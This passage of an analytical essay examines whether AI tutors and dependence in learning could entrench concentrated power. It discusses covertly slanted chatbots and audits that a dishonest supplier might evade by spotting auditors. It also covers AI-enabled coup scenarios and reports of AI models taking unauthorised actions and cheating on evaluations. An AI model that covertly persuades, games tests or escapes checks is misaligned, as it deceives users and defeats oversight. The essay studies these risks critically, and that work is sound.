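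An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favouring one side. They argued for that side more often, and their answers to a survey afterwards favoured it too. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts among more than 2,500 people on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Most people did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not remove the effect.

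The writers could reject any suggestion and presumably thought the opinions were their own, which resembles what Freire called massification. Pupils write essays far more often than they debate policy with a chatbot, so a slanted writing assistant may be the more realistic danger in schools. But both studies measured opinions soon after one short task, so they do not show how a year of such help would affect them.

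In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot for twelve weeks. During the last eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some people's views of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about UBI. In an earlier test, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to be positive about it with some people and balanced with the rest.

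| What people experienced | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments about UBI | 0.034 SD |
| One open argument about UBI | 0.36 SD |
| A set discussion of social media with a slanted chatbot | 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD three weeks later |

The hidden arguments did little partly because they were rare. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it do so. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise UBI did not change their views more, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. A passing remark about UBI at the end of an answer about household budgets is also a much weaker argument than a whole conversation about it.

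Some people noticed the slant. On average, participants rated the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it, with both differences under 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that slanted its chatbot could lose customers, and would lose more if the chatbot argued harder.

### From a few weeks to years of tutoring

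School removes the main obstacle to the hidden arguments, which was that the subject had to come up in conversation. A teacher assigns the Civil War to the history pupil, who studies it for weeks and then takes an exam on it. She is most like the people who had to discuss social media. Among them, a slanted chatbot had about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about UBI, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the two subjects differ.

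Multiplying that effect by the number of lessons in a school year would be a mistake, because a second conversation on the same subject probably does less than the first, and much of the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their arguments with AI about policy, and found that the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Regular lessons could renew the effect, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether it would then hold steady or grow.

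The study of Chinese textbooks is better evidence of what years of teaching can do. Three years of studying the textbooks changed students' opinions less than one open argument about UBI did, but the change was still present when researchers surveyed students one to three years after they left school.

An AI tutor might have a larger effect than those textbooks, because it can answer a sceptical pupil with a dozen more claims in a few seconds, which a textbook cannot do. The Chinese students also had teachers and classmates who could offer another view, while the history pupil checks her classmate's objection by asking the chatbot that misled her. But a pupil who has often caught the tutor making mistakes may trust it less than a printed book.

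All these persuasion experiments used adults. Even four-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been right before, so children would tend to believe a tutor that is right about fractions and photosynthesis when it slants an answer about slavery. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, people compared the lengths of lines while three small robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Adults ignored the robots, but children aged seven to nine made more mistakes with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. The task was trivial and children could see the right answer for themselves, so the experiment may not tell us much about history lessons, where they can't.

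Noticing the bias would also protect pupils less than it protects adult customers, who can switch to another chatbot. A pupil usually has to use the one her school or government has chosen, as in El Salvador's agreement with xAI. She could still discount the tutor's political content if she can learn about politics elsewhere.

My guess is that years of slanted tutoring would shift the average pupil's opinions modestly, more on unfamiliar subjects, and that some pupils would not change their views or would move the other way. That would not make a whole country believe the official line, but a shift of a few percentage points can decide a close election.

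### Publishing a tutor's instructions

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could see each change. It also promised that a team would watch for bad answers around the clock.

Publishing Grok's instructions did not prevent another failure. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies to users on X. Because the instructions were public, readers quickly found a recent line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed it. But the company mainly blamed outdated code, which for 16 hours had given Grok further instructions that were not in the published text.

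A school could require its supplier to publish the AI tutor's instructions and a dated record of every edit. If an edit changed the instructions so that the tutor presented slavery as one economic factor among several, a historian could object the same day. But the school would still have to trust that the tutor was using the published text, and the instructions would not reveal a slant that the supplier had introduced during training. Trump's order on federal AI purchases has the same limits, because it lets suppliers meet its transparency requirement partly by disclosing their instructions.

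Disclosure alone may not stop teaching materials from influencing what pupils believe. China's government openly stated its political aims for the textbooks, and students' opinions still shifted. Published instructions are more useful to a school board or journalist who can get a bad edit reversed than to a pupil doing homework.

### Auditing what the tutor says

Outside auditors can test a tutor's answers without knowing how the supplier produced them. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits because even hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's text. Their chatbot raised UBI in about one conversation in thirty, so an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one mention. The auditor would then have to compare how often that chatbot and an ordinary one mention UBI, since ordinary chatbots also bring it up occasionally.

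For a history tutor, an auditor could ask the same questions every month and look for changes. Chatbots vary their answers, so each question needs many repetitions. Suppose the auditor asks 100 times why the Civil War began, and the tutor puts slavery first in 95 of its answers. A month later it does so in only 80. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples would typically vary by chance, is:

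√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046

The fall of 0.15 is more than three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the auditor had asked only ten times each month, a similar fall would have been very weak evidence of a real change.

A dishonest supplier could try to recognise the auditor's accounts and give them better answers, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. It could also slant the tutor for pupils in one state only. Auditors would therefore need to review real conversations from volunteers, with the names removed, as well as asking their own questions. They would also have to look for omissions. A tutor that never mentions the abolitionist Frederick Douglass may not say anything false, so an auditor would notice the omission only by comparing its lessons with a list of what a good course includes.

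Somebody has to write that list, and historians disagree about what belongs on it. An auditor can avoid part of the argument by reporting what has changed in the tutor and letting the school board decide whether it matters. This doesn't work if the supplier slanted the tutor from the start, because there is no better version to compare it with. The auditor would then have to compare the tutor with textbooks and rival tutors, preferably from suppliers in more than one country.

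China already requires a test much like an audit, with a bank of questions, a sample of answers and a pass mark, but the test checks that models follow the official line. An audit protects pupils only if no supplier or government can choose all the questions. Universities, teachers' unions and opposition parties could each submit some, and the auditor could publish every answer. If a government did not allow this, researchers abroad could still test the AI tutor, as Pan and Xu tested Chinese models, but they could not make a school stop using it.

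## Could dependence in learning make concentrated power last?

Even if slanted tutoring changed opinions only modestly, people who already held great power could keep it without convincing everyone, as long as too few people could stop them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost their influence over important decisions, and they have no realistic way to get it back. The best-known accounts of how AI could lead to extreme power mostly explain how people would lose that influence, while dependence in learning is more relevant to whether they could regain it.

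### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies have served people fairly well largely because they could not function without them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. People also have influence through votes and boycotts, but much of their influence comes from being needed. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI firms and police its streets with machines that would never refuse an order.

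Power could become concentrated without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their neighbours. AI firms can then spend their growing profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more people. Power might end up with a few owners, or with AI systems that no human effectively controls.

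Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to invest in the skills for it, even if AI cannot do the job yet. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A hospital that expects AI to read its X-rays might stop training radiologists. Five years later, it could have so few that it has to use the AI, even if the AI is not good enough. A government that relies on AI profits for revenue also has less reason to pay for its citizens' education.

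The paper attributes public schooling partly to the state's need for workers and soldiers. It cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. It also cites Paglayan's research, but this only partly fits the explanation because the governments she studied mainly feared rebellion. A government that no longer needed workers but still feared the public would have good reason to keep its schools open and teach obedience in them.

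Oil states provide a rough test because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how governments become less responsive when they don't depend on the public for money. Saudi Arabia used its oil money to build free schools and universities, and nearly all its young people can read, but Saudis cannot vote out their king. This suggests that schools can survive in a state that doesn't rely on taxpayers, and that schooling alone doesn't give people power. However, Saudi Arabia needed educated people to work as doctors and administrators, and a state with very capable AI might not.

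*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A war, a financial crash or a revolt by voters could interrupt that progress, giving people a chance to take back some of the work. Whether they could do so would depend partly on what they had learned to do.

### A small group that seizes control

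*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and about half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed. Advanced AI could do those people's work. A head of state might commission military AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models, including copies that the government later buys, to serve that person. Or a few people might have sole use of AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

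None of these routes depends on education. A general with an army of loyal drones could seize power whether or not students learn to write. Education comes up only as background, in the notes to 80,000 Hours' interview with Davidson, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. According to the notes, democracies could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed "educated, informed, and empowered citizens" to use new technology, and advanced AI is likely to reverse this.

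Educated people can bargain with a government that needs their work, but only if they can also organise. The Soviet Union needed millions of engineers and educated them, yet it remained a dictatorship for about seventy years. If there were a coup, dependence in learning would therefore matter mainly afterwards, when the new rulers might have decades to run the schools.

### Too few people able to run things

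Suppose a government wants to break with its only AI supplier. It needs people who can teach classes, process tax returns and run waterworks without that supplier's systems. If nobody under forty has learned how, the supplier knows that the government cannot leave. Citizens who wanted to strike against a government that controlled the AI would be in the same position.

Two recent papers model how quickly this could happen. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year. On that rate alone, they would lose half of it in a little over eight years:

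0.92^8.3 ≈ 0.50

The paper also tries annual rates from 3% to 15%. The halfway point would come after about 23 years at the lowest rate and about four years at the highest. The paper's evidence does little to narrow this range. It justifies the 8% rate partly with research that found people losing 10% to 15% of a skill every month. Losses that fast would compound to roughly 70% or more in a year, so they can't support an annual rate of 8%.

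*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a sharper change, in which people keep most of their abilities until AI reaches a certain level of capability, and then their independence collapses. This follows from the model's equations, so it doesn't show that a real school system would behave this way. The model's remedy is more useful because a school could try it. In the model, people keep most of their capability if they do 20% of tasks without AI, which for a school would mean one day a week. Occasional AI failures also help in the model, because they make people practise.

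Institutions have recovered lost skills before. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads had forgotten how to make one of the materials in them. The agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew it had left. It eventually relearned how to make the material, but this added about $69 million in costs and at least a year's delay. The agency had money, time and other experts, which a country under pressure from its only supplier might lack.

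A country could lose the skill of teaching and, as the Truthout essay warned, struggle to rebuild it. Cambodia had to rebuild its school system after the Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979 and killed or drove out most of its teachers. Nearly a million children were back in school within about a year, but many of their teachers had only a few years of schooling themselves, and the quality of teaching stayed poor for decades. Cambodia's experience suggests that a country that abandoned AI could reopen classrooms quickly, but a generation of pupils might learn much less. Voters might keep an AI supplier they disliked rather than accept that loss.

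### Too few people able to check the supplier's work

A country needs far fewer people to check an AI system than to do its work. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares AI to elected representatives. Citizens can safely leave lawmaking to others as long as enough of them can understand, criticise and replace the people they elect. A society could likewise delegate much of its work to AI if some people could build the systems, others could interpret them, and those affected could challenge them. The paper calls the loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution". It warns that the harm may not show up in any single bad decision, because each answer can be accurate while the public becomes less able to understand the reasons for it.

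*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how people who leave financial or career decisions to AI may lose the ability to recognise bad advice, and so rely on AI more. Not everyone needs to keep this ability for the public to be safe, but the people who keep it must not all work for the AI's supplier.

Checking work can be much easier than doing it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous questions in mathematics. If a proof is written in a suitable computer language, a small program can check every step, so mathematicians can catch errors in work they could not have produced. They still need to know enough to confirm that the program checked the right statement.

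No such program can tell whether a history tutor has left out Frederick Douglass. People would probably use another AI system to check for that, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of government AI may come to depend on still more AI. This is a serious problem if both systems come from one supplier, but rival firms have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, and people with ordinary skills can compare their systems' answers. Rival systems could therefore make up for a good deal of lost expertise, unless a government gave all the suppliers the same orders.

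### Teachers who can refuse

One AI tutor could also teach a whole country with the same slant. The Truthout essay argues that thousands of teachers are a check on this because each can dissent, protest or quietly teach something else.

Suppose a government orders 50,000 history teachers to call slavery a minor cause of the American Civil War, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. About 5,000 would refuse, and a pupil who had four history teachers would have about a 34% chance of having at least one who refused (1 − 0.9⁴). Now suppose one AI tutor teaches everyone, and the team that runs it also has a 10% chance of refusing. The same share of lessons would be slanted on average, but there would be a 90% chance that every pupil's lessons were slanted. With 50,000 independent teachers, that would almost certainly never happen. The teachers who refused could also tell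 parents and reporters what they had been ordered to say.

Real teachers are much less independent than this. The Truthout essay itself reports that 20 American states have banned the teaching of critical race theory, and each ban applies to every public school teacher in the state. Many teachers go further than the law requires. In a 2023 survey by the research organisation RAND, 65% of American teachers said they had limited discussion of political and social issues in class, including more than half of those under no state or local restriction.

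Large numbers of teachers help guard against concentrated power only if they are willing to resist and can count on one another. By 1937 about 97% of German teachers belonged to the Nazi teachers' league. In Norway, under German occupation, most teachers refused to join a similar organisation in 1942. The government arrested about a thousand of them and sent several hundred to forced labour in the Arctic, but the others held out and the government gave up within the year. Norway's teachers had an underground network and strong support from parents.

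Teachers' freedom also protects teachers who are wrong. In a 2007 survey, about 13% of American high school biology teachers explicitly advocated creationism in class. A central tutor could have given their pupils a better lesson on evolution. But variety among teachers has some value as a check on power even when some of them are mistaken, because pupils from different classes can find out that they disagree.

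A school could lose that variety without dismissing anyone. Poiesis' *AI in Higher Education & Technologies of Control*, a newsletter by the Truthout essay's author, points out that teachers may use AI to create lessons and evaluate students while the students use it to study. If 50,000 teachers all prepare lessons with one chatbot, a change to that chatbot can reach every class. The teachers could still refuse to teach something they knew was false, but they might not notice that it was. Keeping teachers in classrooms therefore protects pupils only if the teachers can prepare some lessons without the chatbot's supplier.

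### Fast forecasts and slow schools

Schools may work too slowly to affect the outcome. A child who began kindergarten in September 2026 will normally finish high school in 2039, and some forecasts put the decisive advances in AI well before then.

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or sooner. Earlier in 2026, he had expected this to take most of a decade. He bases his forecast partly on the pace inside AI companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more worried. He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November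 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to advance more slowly than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert in an explosion of progress before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He disagrees with the others in the debate mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up its own development without much more computing power or data.

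Even on Erdil's timetable, few adults would have learned with AI throughout their schooling. The table gives rough shares of American adults, assuming that the country's age structure stays much as it is now:

| Group | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 in 2023, so could have used AI for part of their schooling | 12% | 29% |
| Started kindergarten in 2026 or later | 0% | 3% |

If Patel is right, somebody could gain extreme power while nearly nine in ten American adults are people who finished school before chatbots were common, so childhood dependence on AI could hardly be the cause. If Erdil is right, that dependence could have contributed, but most voters would still have learned without AI at some stage.

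Adults can become dependent sooner, since workplaces can change how people work much faster than schools can educate a generation. *The enrichment paradox* cites a 21% fall in the rate at which doctors detected precancerous growths when they lost an AI assistant they had used for 12 weeks. A government department that stopped hiring trainees could run short of skilled staff in five years.

Rapid progress would also change what skills are good for. If AI outperformed every expert by 2030, even excellent schools could not produce people who matched it. But a country that wanted to leave its AI supplier would need only enough skilled people to keep hospitals and power stations running about as well as they did in 2020, before anyone had these systems.

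The timing objection is therefore strong against the claim that schools will produce a takeover, but weaker against the claim that they could prolong one. Someone who took power in 2029 could decide what children learned in 2039, and by 2060 most working-age adults would have attended those schools.

Power can also start to concentrate outside politics and education. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Firms that own or rent most of the world's AI hardware could have great power even if every pupil still learned from books.

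### Pupils who had no teacher

AI may also weaken concentrated power by teaching people whom the powerful have kept ignorant. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that AI can offer educational support on a scale human teachers can't, although they mention this as a reason people will adopt AI.

The Taliban have barred Afghan girls from secondary school since 2021. A fifteen-year-old in Kabul who learns algebra and English from a chatbot depends on it, since she has no good substitute, but this dependence reduces the Taliban's control over her. She can do more than she could before, and she would keep what she had learned if the chatbot disappeared.

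An AI tutor gives other people some control over an Afghan girl's learning. The supplier can withdraw from the country, and the Taliban can cut the connection, as they did in 2025 when they shut down the internet nationwide for about two days. An open-weight model on a laptop would avoid both problems, if her family could afford the laptop and keep it charged. The benefit also depends on who chooses the tutor. An official Taliban tutor might teach every girl to read without ever mentioning that women in other countries become judges.

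The risk that dependence on AI for learning will make concentrated power last is greatest where AI replaces good teachers and several sources of information. Even a biased AI tutor could make a pupil who had neither better able to question the people in charge, because she could then read material the tutor didn't provide.

### Cause, amplifier or symptom?

Dependence in learning would be a cause of concentrated power if the power could not have arisen without it. It would be an amplifier if the power arose some other way but dependence made it greater or helped it last longer. It would be a symptom if dependence and concentrated power both resulted from something else, such as AI replacing human work. In that case, better schools would make little difference to who held power.

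Dependence in learning seems mainly to strengthen concentrated power that has other causes. The routes to extreme power in *AI-Enabled Coups* do not need it, and the shorter forecasts leave too little time for it to develop. In El Salvador, President Bukele's party already held nearly every seat in the legislature when the government agreed to put Grok in schools, so political power was concentrated there first. But a population with few people who could run or check important systems would find it harder to undo a seizure of power. There is also a fairly good case that dependence is a symptom of people losing power. If employers stopped needing skilled people, schools might well teach less, and people would lose bargaining power even if schools taught as much as before.

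Different observations would support each view:

| Role | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Schools come to depend on a supplier first, and its owners or political allies gain wider power afterwards | Power concentrates just as often where schools do not depend on AI |
| Amplifier | After an abuse of power, places with more dependent schools take longer to reverse it than similar places | Both recover equally fast |
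| Symptom | Skills decline as employers stop needing them, even where schools use little AI | Schools that preserve unaided skills help people keep their influence, even though AI does just as much of the work |

Comparing countries would be hard because governments that dislike checks on their power may also prefer a single AI tutor they can control. El Salvador and Estonia would probably differ politically even if neither had bought any AI. Researchers would do better to compare districts under the same government whose contracts started in different years for reasons unrelated to politics.

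It would also be better to test a country's ability to recover before somebody abuses power. Kulveit and colleagues want measures of human influence over education but don't propose specific ones. Some would be fairly easy to collect. After an AI outage, officials could record how long schools and government offices took to resume normal work. They could plant errors in a tutor's lessons or an agency's reports and count how many people found them without using the supplier's AI. They could also track how many people were training as teachers and auditors. If outages caused longer disruption each year and fewer people found the errors, the country would be losing its ability to recover, whoever was in charge.

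## Are institutions the real risk, rather than machines?

Critics of AI often say that the danger lies in the institutions that control the machines. They can mean at least three different things:

- Strong claim: machines pose no danger of their own.
- Middle claim: most harm will come through the firms and governments that direct machines.
- Weak claim: machines can be dangerous, but institutions decide whether the danger turns into harm.

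A school board would act differently on each claim. If machines are harmless by themselves, the board only needs a supplier it can trust. If most harm comes through firms and governments, the board should worry mainly about who can change the AI tutor. If institutions determine whether a danger turns into harm, the board needs staff who can notice when the tutor goes wrong, whatever the cause.

### Who makes each claim

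The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has put money into xAI, came close to the strong claim in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill people, arguing that AI is only mathematics and code that people own and control. He most feared that an institution, the Chinese state, would get ahead in AI.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that describing large models as intelligent agents is "fundamentally misconceived". They see a model as being like a library, a way for people to use information that other people have gathered. This does not establish the strong claim that institutions are the real risk rather than machines, since things that are not agents, such as asbestos, can still hurt people.

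The middle claim is more common. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". An essay in Common Dreams applies a similar view to schools. It argues that a few corporations program computers and, in effect, program everyone else to fit in with them, and that researchers treat reluctant teachers as an obstacle.

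The best-measured harm in schools doesn't fit the middle claim well. The Chinese pupils' exam results fell when they had AI do their homework, and no firm or government had told them to do that. But the firms did offer products that would do the homework, and a critic could fairly hold them responsible for that.

Harvey Brooks, a physicist who advised the American government on science, made an early version of the weak claim at a 1979 conference, where he argued that technology is disastrous when it enters a society with weak values and little sense of collective welfare (Daedalus, *Modern Technology*, 1980). Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written one of the first chatbots, agreed and thought America was such a society. Michael Maccoby added that when schools no longer know what they are educating for, they let technological experts set the curriculum.

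Brooks also suggested that technology works better in schools that ask for it than in schools that have it pushed on them. Weizenbaum thought that a school's asking for it made a good result more likely but did not guarantee one. Google pushed Gemini on schools when it switched it on by default for many pupils, whereas Estonia chose its suppliers and helped to design its pupils' app.

Industrial accidents make the weak claim plausible. In the early 1980s Union Carbide handled the same poisonous chemical, methyl isocyanate, at plants in West Virginia and in Bhopal, India. In December 1984 the chemical leaked at Bhopal, where important safety equipment was switched off or out of order, and killed thousands of people. But the weak claim is true of nearly anything dangerous, so a school can learn very little from it about how dangerous AI is.

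### Machines that do what nobody asked

The strong claim does not fit the evidence. AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in October that AI models had taken unauthorised actions against real people during a test in July, though no harm resulted. In a separate July report, AISI said it had found cheating in all its evaluations of how well models can hack. The models' makers had not asked for any of this, so kinder owners alone would not have prevented it.

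In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also call it a category error to see large models as future agents with motives of their own. They compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense a great deal of information into something people can act on. A price, for example, condenses the costs and wishes of thousands of people into one number.

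This comparison does not show that AI is safe. A market has no motives either, but a bank run can ruin people nobody wished to harm. Similarly, a person attacked by an AI system is in the same danger whether or not the system wants anything.

Farrell and Shalizi better explain how such systems shift power without anyone noticing. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, could mix good grain into poor until the batch just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. An AI tutor that marks essays also discards most of what is in them. A pupil who loses marks for an unusual argument may find it equally hard to explain what went wrong.

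### Owners who do not fully control their machines

AI that doesn't follow instructions is also a problem for the argument about power, which assumes that owners can make AI do what they want. Farrell and Shalizi quote a 2025 prediction by Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, that executives would say "jump" and up to millions of AI agents would ask "how high?" If the agents sometimes do something else, owning them gives a person less power than Ball expected.

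Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than critics fear. Nobody knows exactly how a model simplifies what it takes in, so it is hard to bias one precisely. A government that succeeded might also mislead itself. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Officials who rely on an AI that avoids awkward subjects could similarly miss a crisis.

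Imperfect control of AI by its owner protects people less against slanted lessons than against a ruler who needs machines to obey for decades. Suppose an AI system follows its owner's instructions 99% of the time. If the owner told it to play down slavery when teaching history, it would do so in 990 of every 1,000 answers, which is more than enough for propaganda. If it replaced soldiers or officials, it would disobey in ten of every 1,000 tasks, and one of those could be a disaster for the owner.

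Making AI more obedient would reduce the danger of it misbehaving but give its owners more power. A school using an AI tutor could then worry less about the tutor misbehaving, but should worry more about whose orders it follows.

### Designs that favour some people over others

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner discusses the maxim that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. He thought this usefully corrected people who ignore who builds machines and why, but he objected that, taken literally, it implies that machines do not matter at all.

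Winner's best example is a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as he knew, nobody had claimed that the developers planned these effects.

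Like the harvester, the most capable AI models cost so much that they would favour large organisations even if every supplier meant well. Few organisations can afford to train one, and replacing the people who run them would not make training cheaper.

In another of Winner's examples, Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory to break a union of skilled workers. He spent about $500,000 on them in the mid-1880s. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them. By the time McCormick gave them up three years later, he had destroyed the union. A government that wanted to get rid of troublesome teachers could likewise replace them with an AI tutor that taught badly. Even if it later dropped the tutor, the teachers' union might already be gone.

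Two designs that do much the same job can also distribute power differently. Winner cites the historian David Noble, who studied two ways of automating machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, while the other followed instructions that engineers could write in an office. The second gave managers more control over the work. A school has a similar choice between an AI tutor whose instructions a teacher can read and rewrite and one that only the supplier can change, even if both run on the same model.

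Some critics go further and argue that certain technologies require a particular political order. Winner quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible "only in a totalitarian state". But France has got most of its electricity from nuclear reactors for about four decades and is still a democracy. AI need not concentrate power either. Farrell and Shalizi expect less centralisation if small, cheap models can do much of what large ones do.

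### When learning no longer seems worthwhile

*AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (Liu, 2026) puts the main blame on cognitive surrender rather than on the machines or their owners. Evan Liu, a recent Harvard graduate, describes learning as a bet on the future. A student who spends three years mastering tax law bets that the knowledge will still be valuable afterwards. If AI offers the same knowledge for almost nothing, she may decide not to study it.

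Suppose that a skill would raise her pay by $10,000 a year for 30 years, or $300,000 in all. If she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI will make the skill worthless, her expected gain falls to about $86,000:

$10,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³⁰) ≈ $86,000

That may not be enough to justify three years of study, and she could conclude this before AI had replaced any tax lawyers.

Liu's evidence is mostly personal. Classmates finished projects in minutes with a few prompts, and writing code with AI left Liu feeling "empty and mindless". Liu also cites a survey in which almost a third of Generation Z were risking money on sports betting, prediction markets or cryptocurrency. Liu takes this as a sign that young people have lost faith in slow rewards, but says AI only accelerated the loss.

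People keep learning things that machines do better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still study chess. But they mostly study it for pleasure, and few people study tax law for pleasure.

If Liu is right, better owners of AI would not solve the problem. A non-profit that gave every school an honest, open-weight tutor could still make learning seem pointless. But institutions could restore some of the reward for learning, for example by requiring accountants and engineers to qualify without AI. The exams would have to test skills that people still need, or students would be right to see them as a waste of time.

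### Institutions as holders of power and as checks on it

In the argument about power, institutions are the threat. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think institutions need protecting. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they argue that AI wears down universities, courts and the press. They say that staff who hand their work to AI lose skills and stop passing them on to newcomers. They also say that software hides decisions people used to argue about, and that colleagues have less to do with one another.

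In one of Hartzog and Silbey's examples, the tax authority tells someone that she owes $100,000 because its AI system found unpaid taxes. Nobody knows exactly how the system reached that figure, so she cannot challenge its reasons. They think such harm follows when AI works as its designers intended, so it doesn't require a rogue machine or a malicious owner.

They also argue that institutions need people who will refuse to go along. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. He was right, and an automated system might have passed the warning on.

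Hartzog and Silbey call AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They reason mainly from how AI works, and some of that reasoning is now out of date. They wrote that AI can rarely produce truly original ideas, but it has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Dwarkesh Patel notes in his November 2026 essay on AI and mathematics. Hartzog and Silbey also concede that many institutions were already slow, expensive and fragile. A court with a two-year backlog might treat people more fairly if AI helped its clerks prepare routine cases.

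Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson think a bureaucracy can use AI legitimately if people remain accountable and staff can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey, who quote them, reply that the pressure to save time and money tends to weaken such rules. Both views could be right, in which case someone outside the bureaucracy would need to enforce the rules.

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as law or education, and "organisation" for a particular court or school. A university could therefore keep its buildings and budget while losing its habit of open argument. But an organisation can also be both a danger and a protection:

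| Organisation | How it could hold power over learners | How it could check someone else's power |
|---|---|---|
| School district | Make every pupil use one tutor | Refuse a supplier's terms |
| Education ministry | Order all tutors to teach an official line | Ban unannounced changes to lessons |
| University | Make all courses depend on one product | Employ historians who expose its errors |
| Court | Enforce a ban on teaching a subject | Overturn the ban |
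| AI firm | Slant its tutor | Refuse a government's order to slant it |

Strengthening an institution does not always protect learners. Some governments built schools to teach obedience, and Illich thought schools made people dependent, though Freire wanted to reform schools. Protecting learners depends more on whether other organisations can stop a school, ministry or firm that abuses its power.

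Law schools provide an encouraging example. Hartzog and Silbey describe how Lexis and other commercial legal databases offered the schools discounts if they trained students on those databases. The schools responded by building free public archives of legal material and helping others do the same. These archives include Cornell's Legal Information Institute and others in Australia and Hong Kong.

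Free archives of court judgments gave the public a substitute for commercial legal databases, although they did not drive out those databases, which American law schools still use widely. Schools could also create a substitute for commercial AI tutors by sharing the cost of running an open-weight one. This would be harder, because courts had already written the judgments that the archives publish, whereas somebody has to pay to train and run a model.

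### People who cannot supervise what they depend on

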